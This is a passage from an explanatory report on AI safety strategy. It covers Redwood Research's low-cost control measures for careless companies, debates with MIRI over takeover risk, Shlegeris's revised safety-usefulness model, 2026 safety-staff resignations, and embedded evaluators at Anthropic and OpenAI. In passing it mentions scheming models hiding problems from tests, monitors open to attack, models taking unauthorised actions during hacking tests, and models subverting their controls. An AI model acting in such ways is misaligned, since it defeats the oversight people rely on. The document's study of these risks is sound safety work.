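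A version of the complaint that does concern Redwood appeared in the comments on *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had first posted on its website. The essay warns that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. Shlegeris and Greenblatt objected that it passed over the period, possibly years long, in which AI might be about as capable as people and could help with safety research.

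A defender of the essay replied that people who hope to make the most of this window end up downplaying how extreme the risk is, because they think many unlikely rescues add up to a substantial reduction in it. The commenter feared that the public would assume some geniuses out of view had the problem under control, as people do with technological fixes for climate change. But the commenter supported Redwood's work and thought Redwood was unusually clear about its limits.

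The earlier illustration shows roughly how much false reassurance would do net harm. The cheap measure cuts the risk under Plan D from 50% to 45%, which lowers the overall risk by two points. Suppose it also makes some companies complacent, so that they follow Plan D instead of Plan C and face a 45% risk instead of 25%. The measure does more harm than good if it shifts more than ten points of probability from Plan C to Plan D.

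Ten points is a lot for one safeguard in one company, but it may not be for a whole research field that gives companies and governments the impression that safety is cheap. Some measures are also more likely than others to reassure people falsely. If a model is scheming, training it to stop misbehaving in tests may remove the evidence of a problem without fixing it. Reviewing what the model did in real use, which the ten employees could do with few resources, is less likely to give false reassurance because it can reveal problems.

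### Whether small gains matter when the risk is very high

Some critics think that even a cheap measure that works and misleads nobody would achieve too little to be worth the effort. Bensinger and colleagues hold that only a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. A commenter on the AI Futures Project scenario, who said they had only skimmed it, estimated a 98% chance of extinction or permanent loss of control if the leading companies continue roughly as they are now. They saw little use in regulating AI research while allowing it to continue, and so rejected Plan A for much the same reason that others reject cheap measures.

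Cutting the risk from 75% to 70% saves as many lives on average as cutting it from 12% to 7%, so a high remaining risk is not enough to make the critics' case. They must also argue that the five-point reduction is not real.

Kokotajlo argued for that claim by comparing AI to cars. He said nobody can build a safe car while spending nothing on safety, because seat belts and airbags cost money. He thinks developers probably cannot build an aligned superintelligence at full speed, and that a few months of delay would probably not be enough, since they may have to stop several times and redo some of their training from the start. If safety requires a minimum delay, a company that accepts only half of it may get much less than half the benefit. That would weaken the case for Plan D and for a two-month Plan C.

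Cheap measures may also fail together. Five measures that would each prevent a fifth of takeovers would reduce a 75% risk to about 25% if they failed independently, but only to 60% if they all worked in the same easy cases and failed in the same hard ones. The commenter who complained about the window similarly said that the hopeful stories all seem likely to fail for related reasons.

In the same discussion, Redwood's side argued for larger gains on the grounds that a takeover requires an AI that is both willing and able, and these conditions may not arrive together. If AIs begin to plot while they are still too weak to succeed, developers can study the plotting and see which remedies work. If AIs become more capable than people before they begin to plot, developers can use them for alignment work. The reply compared AI to a dragon whose owners can learn from it while it is too young to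 burn down the city, but still have to be right the first time once it is grown, however slowly it grows. Redwood's side accepted that some risk was unavoidable but saw no reason to think that lessons from weaker AIs would probably fail to carry over to stronger ones, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

The value of most cheap measures depends on how similar the two situations are, which neither analogy settles. The people arguing for Redwood's position did not consider their arguments very robust, and they expected better odds mainly if the window was long. One commenter on their side suggested that three years with near-human AI would make a takeover about three times less likely, but a careless company might not use those years for safety.

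Nate Soares of MIRI also doubts that Plan A would work as written, though he called it the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen. He expects that humans and AIs working together on alignment would probably arrive at wrong answers, and that people would press on when they should back off. He prefers Plan S, the shutdown, but thinks Plan A is worth attempting, partly because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch. Plan A rejects Plan S on the grounds that governments would be hard to persuade and the agreement would not last, though one of its authors conceded in the comments that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

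### Bets that pay off in a minority of futures

A common objection to ambitious plans is that too many unlikely things have to go right. thezvi quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who at first thought this about Plan A but then decided that the plan looked improbable because the problem is very hard.

One commenter on *AI 2040* went further and argued that people should put most of their energy into unlikely futures in which humanity gets lucky. Card players call this playing to one's outs. A losing player assumes that the next card will be one that could save the hand, because any other card loses anyway. The commenter thought that a sudden surge of political will was one of the likelier pieces of luck, and that it would be wasted if nobody had a good plan ready.

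The work of Shlegeris's ten employees also depends on conditions that may not hold. It makes a difference only if the company is careless, its AI is misaligned, the safeguard works and nothing else would have prevented the disaster. Preparing for a Plan A that has a 10% chance of happening can be a better or worse bet, depending on how much the preparation helps, so a low probability alone doesn't show that either approach is worse.

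A reader in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* doubted that such a strange document could persuade politicians. Even so, the document may help other people judge politicians' proposals. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who worked on Plan A, recalled Kokotajlo explaining that it should serve as a floor, meaning that anyone who proposes a different AI policy should be able to say where it leads and whether that is at least as good.

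Kokotajlo has moved towards steps that require less agreement. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Since Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, he expects this to slow both. His shorter list of policies includes tracking AI chips, limiting the share of compute that companies spend on research, and protecting whistleblowers. Whistleblower protection would also help ten worried employees in a careless company report what they found with less fear of losing their jobs.

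## 2026: Shlegeris narrows the heuristic, and safety staff debate leaving

By the summer of 2026 Shlegeris was less attached to the idea of a few insiders installing safeguards that need few resources. He explained why in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay online by 30 July. Most of it is about a simple model he often used to think about safety projects, and when using that model leads to bad decisions.

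### Better techniques or a bigger budget

In the model, a developer trades the safety of its AI against its usefulness, and will give up only a limited amount of usefulness, called its safety budget. Someone who wants more safety can improve the techniques, so that the same sacrifice yields more safety, or persuade the developer to sacrifice more. A bigger budget can mean anything from adding safeguards, which sacrifices little usefulness, to not training or deploying an AI whose risks the developer cannot control.

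Shlegeris offers several ways to measure usefulness. One is how fast the developer moves towards its goals, compared with how fast it would move if it ignored the danger from its own AI. By this measure, a safeguard might slow the developer by, say, 20%.

The model best fits a rushed reasonable developer, which Shlegeris assumes shares all of the adviser's values and beliefs. Like the adviser, the company looks for the largest reduction in risk per unit of cost. It has presumably also set the budget that the adviser would choose in its place, so better techniques or a longer lead would help it more than pressure to spend more.

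If extra capability brings diminishing returns, a reasonable developer will spend more on safety as it becomes more powerful, so its capability research increases its safety budget. Shlegeris thinks the effect is weaker in practice, because advances spread to rivals through products, new hires, party conversations and hacking.

The model can also fit a company that cares much less about the risk, as long as people who do care have leverage over it. In the clearest case, valuable employees threaten to quit, and the company agrees to make concessions up to a fixed budget. The employees choose the concessions that reduce risk most within that budget, and because they work there, they can see whether the company keeps its word. Such a company does less to reduce risk than a careful one but uses its safety budget just as efficiently, and the January 2025 advice to keep measures cheap and convenient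 still holds.

### When cheapness is the wrong measure

The model fails when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs or priorities, because the company then tries to satisfy them. If employees complain based on opinions they haven't thought through, it adopts whatever most easily appeases them. Outside assessors need arguments that some important audience will find reasonable, so they focus on what they can justify to that audience, and the company focuses on the same things. Advocates of a law have to choose safeguards in advance, favour ones that outsiders can verify, and worry about how company lobbyists will change the text.

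A law that limited the total risk of AI takeover would avoid much of this trouble, since each company could look for the cheapest way to comply. Shlegeris finds such a law implausible. He expects companies to impose a risk of around 10% or 20% a year, and thinks governments that believed this would do something far more drastic than debate which figure to allow. If a regulator does require companies to show that their risk is below some threshold, he expects the threshold to be acceptable but the companies' assessments to be wrong.

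An example with invented numbers shows how the better request can change. Suppose a company uses its most capable AI to write software while a second model watches for suspicious behaviour. One possible measure is for engineers to investigate each alarm until they understand its cause. Another is to run the AI only on machines with no internet connection.

| | Investigate every alarm | Keep the AI offline |
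|---|---|---|
| Slowdown for the company | 1% | 3% |
| Cut in takeover risk if the company does it properly | 4 points | 3 points |
| Chance that outside pressure gets the company to do it properly | 10% | 60% |
| Expected cut from outside pressure | 0.4 points | 1.8 points |

Employees negotiating directly would ask for the investigations first, since they cut risk by four points for each 1% of slowdown, against one point for the offline rule. A regulator would struggle to enforce investigations, because from outside, an engineer who understood an alarm looks the same as one who merely marked it as resolved. The company therefore has little reason to do the work. The offline rule is easier to enforce because an inspector can check for a network connection. If the two requests take equal effort to promote, a campaigner should ask for the offline rule, although it causes three times the slowdown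 and would do less good if the company did both properly. Investigations would become the better request again only if the chance of the company doing them properly rose above 45%, because 45% of four points is 1.8, the offline rule's expected reduction.

Shlegeris calls the missing consideration political feasibility, or how much of their own resources advocates must use to get a measure adopted. The cost to the company affects feasibility a good deal, but he thinks other factors may matter more, including how easy the request is to understand and verify, and which groups happen to like it.

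Researchers should therefore favour developing techniques that still work when a company is not very sincere about them. This is one reason Shlegeris has liked control, which he thinks outsiders can evaluate more robustly than alignment. Advocates can no longer assume that a company with a bigger safety budget will spend it well. They can try to make the company more anxious to reduce risk, or to appear to be reducing it, and then try to keep it from responding with safety theatre, or they can campaign for particular actions.

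A commenter on the essay raised a different problem. They wanted a set of low-effort control techniques that companies could readily adopt, but feared that AI's improving hacking ability would wipe out many of the gains. Many monitors are themselves open to attack, and companies fairly often test models without their usual refusals, giving them explicit targets to attack under lighter monitoring. The incidents that led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some training in 2026 fit this description, since their models took the unauthorised actions during tests of hacking ability.

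### What Shlegeris kept and what he revised

Shlegeris still holds that anyone developing a safety technique should consider whether it will be very expensive or inconvenient. He also still thinks it "reasonably likely" that a few people inside AI companies, using techniques that require few resources, will be an important source of risk reduction. The trade-off between safety and usefulness remains crucial for them, although how burdensome a technique is may depend largely on how easily it fits the way their company is organised.

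But he wrote that he was "less into this theory of change" than when he described the ten employees, and relatively more in favour of pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices. He planned to write more about this shift in his views.

The essay gives only part of the reason. Shlegeris thinks that he and Greenblatt benefited from taking a company's perspective when they began to work on control. Company staff often complain that safety researchers make impractical suggestions, and the two men learned from the exercise to look for better trade-offs. But Shlegeris also makes a mild version of the charge of defeatism against himself. He worries that the exercise biased him towards thinking about how best to use weak influence, and away from thinking about how to cause major changes in how companies handle catastrophically dangerous AI.

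Shlegeris does not report that insiders tried the easy-to-adopt measures and failed, so his change of mind is weak evidence about whether such measures work. It is stronger evidence about where an extra researcher or campaigner should put their effort. He still trusts the heuristic as advice for people with little power inside a company and for those who build tools for them, but no longer as a guide to everything else.

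### Whether concerned employees should stay

If a few insiders can do so much good, a worried employee who resigns may make matters worse. A reader of *Ten people on the inside* therefore asked whether fewer safety staff should quit in protest. Shlegeris answered that he had talked to many people who left because they thought their company was not cautious enough, but that he would not usually call it protest. He said most had found the work very unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere, and most had not directly criticised the company afterwards.

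He usually advised such people against leaving if the company had very few safety staff, though it depended on their skills. He considered Anthropic an exception because so many people there would try to implement reasonable techniques that one more would add much less. He thought it might still make sense to work there, especially for someone who wanted to do exportable research.

Other commenters disputed his account of why people had left. One thought that only one or two people had quit a leading company over its safety policies, and that none of them had seen staying as a viable option. Another counted around six who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk when they announced their departure. The disagreement was partly about wording. A former OpenAI employee said that untrustworthy leadership had been a significant reason for leaving, but bad safety policies had not. This person thought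 it was really hard to know which policies a company should adopt, and that many of the policies safety people had pushed for were mostly symbolic. The former employee saw better security as the clearest exception, but said that someone leaving over security should first find out what protections the company had and raise specific objections internally.

One reader suggested that the people leaving may have left because safety work at their companies can't succeed, which they are better placed to judge than outsiders. That is possible, but if Shlegeris is right about their motives, the departures don't show it. A researcher may reasonably leave a job that makes them miserable, even if someone with more patience, and more interest in getting safeguards installed than in research, could do it effectively.

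The resignations of 2026 were more public. In early September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, writing that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected every rival to behave worse.

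Two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with some of what he said and kept their jobs, which suggests that employees who stay can say quite a lot in public, at least at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

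Coxon's departure does not conflict with Shlegeris's advice. He had spent three years researching model training, so his leaving did not reduce the number of people working on safety, and he left the one company that Shlegeris had exempted.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, had resigned by early October after three and a half years at the company. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) described his essay in *The Atlantic*, in which he argued that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. He wanted the kind of rigour expected at a nuclear plant, much as advocates of safety cases do. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

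Robinson mainly objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as systems became more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which relayed a TechCrunch report. If he is right, OpenAI resembles the company in Shlegeris's scenario, and the work of its remaining safety staff would be more important but less likely to be enough. Employees also can't always choose to stay. Bot Mutiny cited reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information, with no known connection to Robinson.

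On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found modern deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to the researchers he trained and those who built on his work. He concedes that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, since it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that each company must win because the others would behave worse.

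Bengio quotes Coxon's description in *Time* of colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and thought the best they could do was "put their head down" and make their own work as safe as possible. Nearly the same description could apply to Shlegeris's ten employees. Shlegeris had presented their role as useful in a bad situation, but Coxon and Bengio see it as part of the reason the situation continues.

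Shlegeris and Bengio are partly answering different questions. Shlegeris was advising individuals. If ten safety staff do the most important work first, the company loses only the least important part when one of them leaves. Bengio was addressing everyone at once, and the company would lose all of that work if all ten left. His appeal is also aimed at people who put safety first, who are the people a careless company most needs. A resignation like Coxon's serves Bengio's purpose with less harm to safety, because it takes a skilled person out of the race and leaves the safeguards in place.

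Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He therefore has an interest in recruiting safety staff, but those who leave their jobs could also continue technical work there.

Resignations may also give the employees who remain more bargaining power. In Shlegeris's negotiation, employees get concessions because they might quit, and that threat is more believable if some colleagues already have. By 12 September, within days of Coxon's announcement, both Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. But the Hugging Face attack had already put both under pressure, so it is hard to say how much Coxon contributed.

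### Evaluators inside the companies

Joe Benton quit Anthropic's safety team in late August but kept working on AI safety, joining METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck.

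On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The company argued that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Evaluators can see that material and tell the public their conclusions.

Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The evaluators can publish what they find, which Shlegeris's ten insiders may not be able to do, but unlike the insiders they have no authority to install safeguards or change anything else.

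Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that it set in advance. Dmytro Sizov's Ukrainian-language report *Anthropic lets independent researchers look "under the hood"* (2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

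METR's next major report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), showed how much a company can still withhold. It examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR described a broader redaction right for this report, which let Anthropic remove any non-public information. METR freely stated its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed this and listed much of the important evidence it could not discuss, so readers know that evidence is missing but have to rely on METR's account of it.

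OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

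In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four evaluators seemed really able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credited the company with choosing credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, but concluded that the programme did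 not meet Altman's commitment.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) pointed out that outside testing of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo argued in September that evaluators therefore need the same access as employees, but it accepted less access in November.

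Some critics doubt that access is enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close socially to the people it would be checking, and has only authority that Anthropic could take away. METR itself had disclosed the social ties. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra raises a more basic worry, that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and that the field has no settled way to measure whether an AI would try to escape human control.

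This is the difficulty Shlegeris had described in July. Assessors have to persuade an audience, and if the company is allowed to remove the most informative evidence, they may have to argue from whatever remains. But an assessor who works inside a company can make more kinds of safety work verifiable. In the invented example, the company neglected to investigate alarms because no outsider could tell whether it had done so properly, but an evaluator who can question any engineer could tell. If that raised the chance of proper investigations from 10% to more than 45%, the cheaper and more effective measure would again be the better one to request. Achieving that increase would be much harder for an evaluator who may speak only to approved employees.
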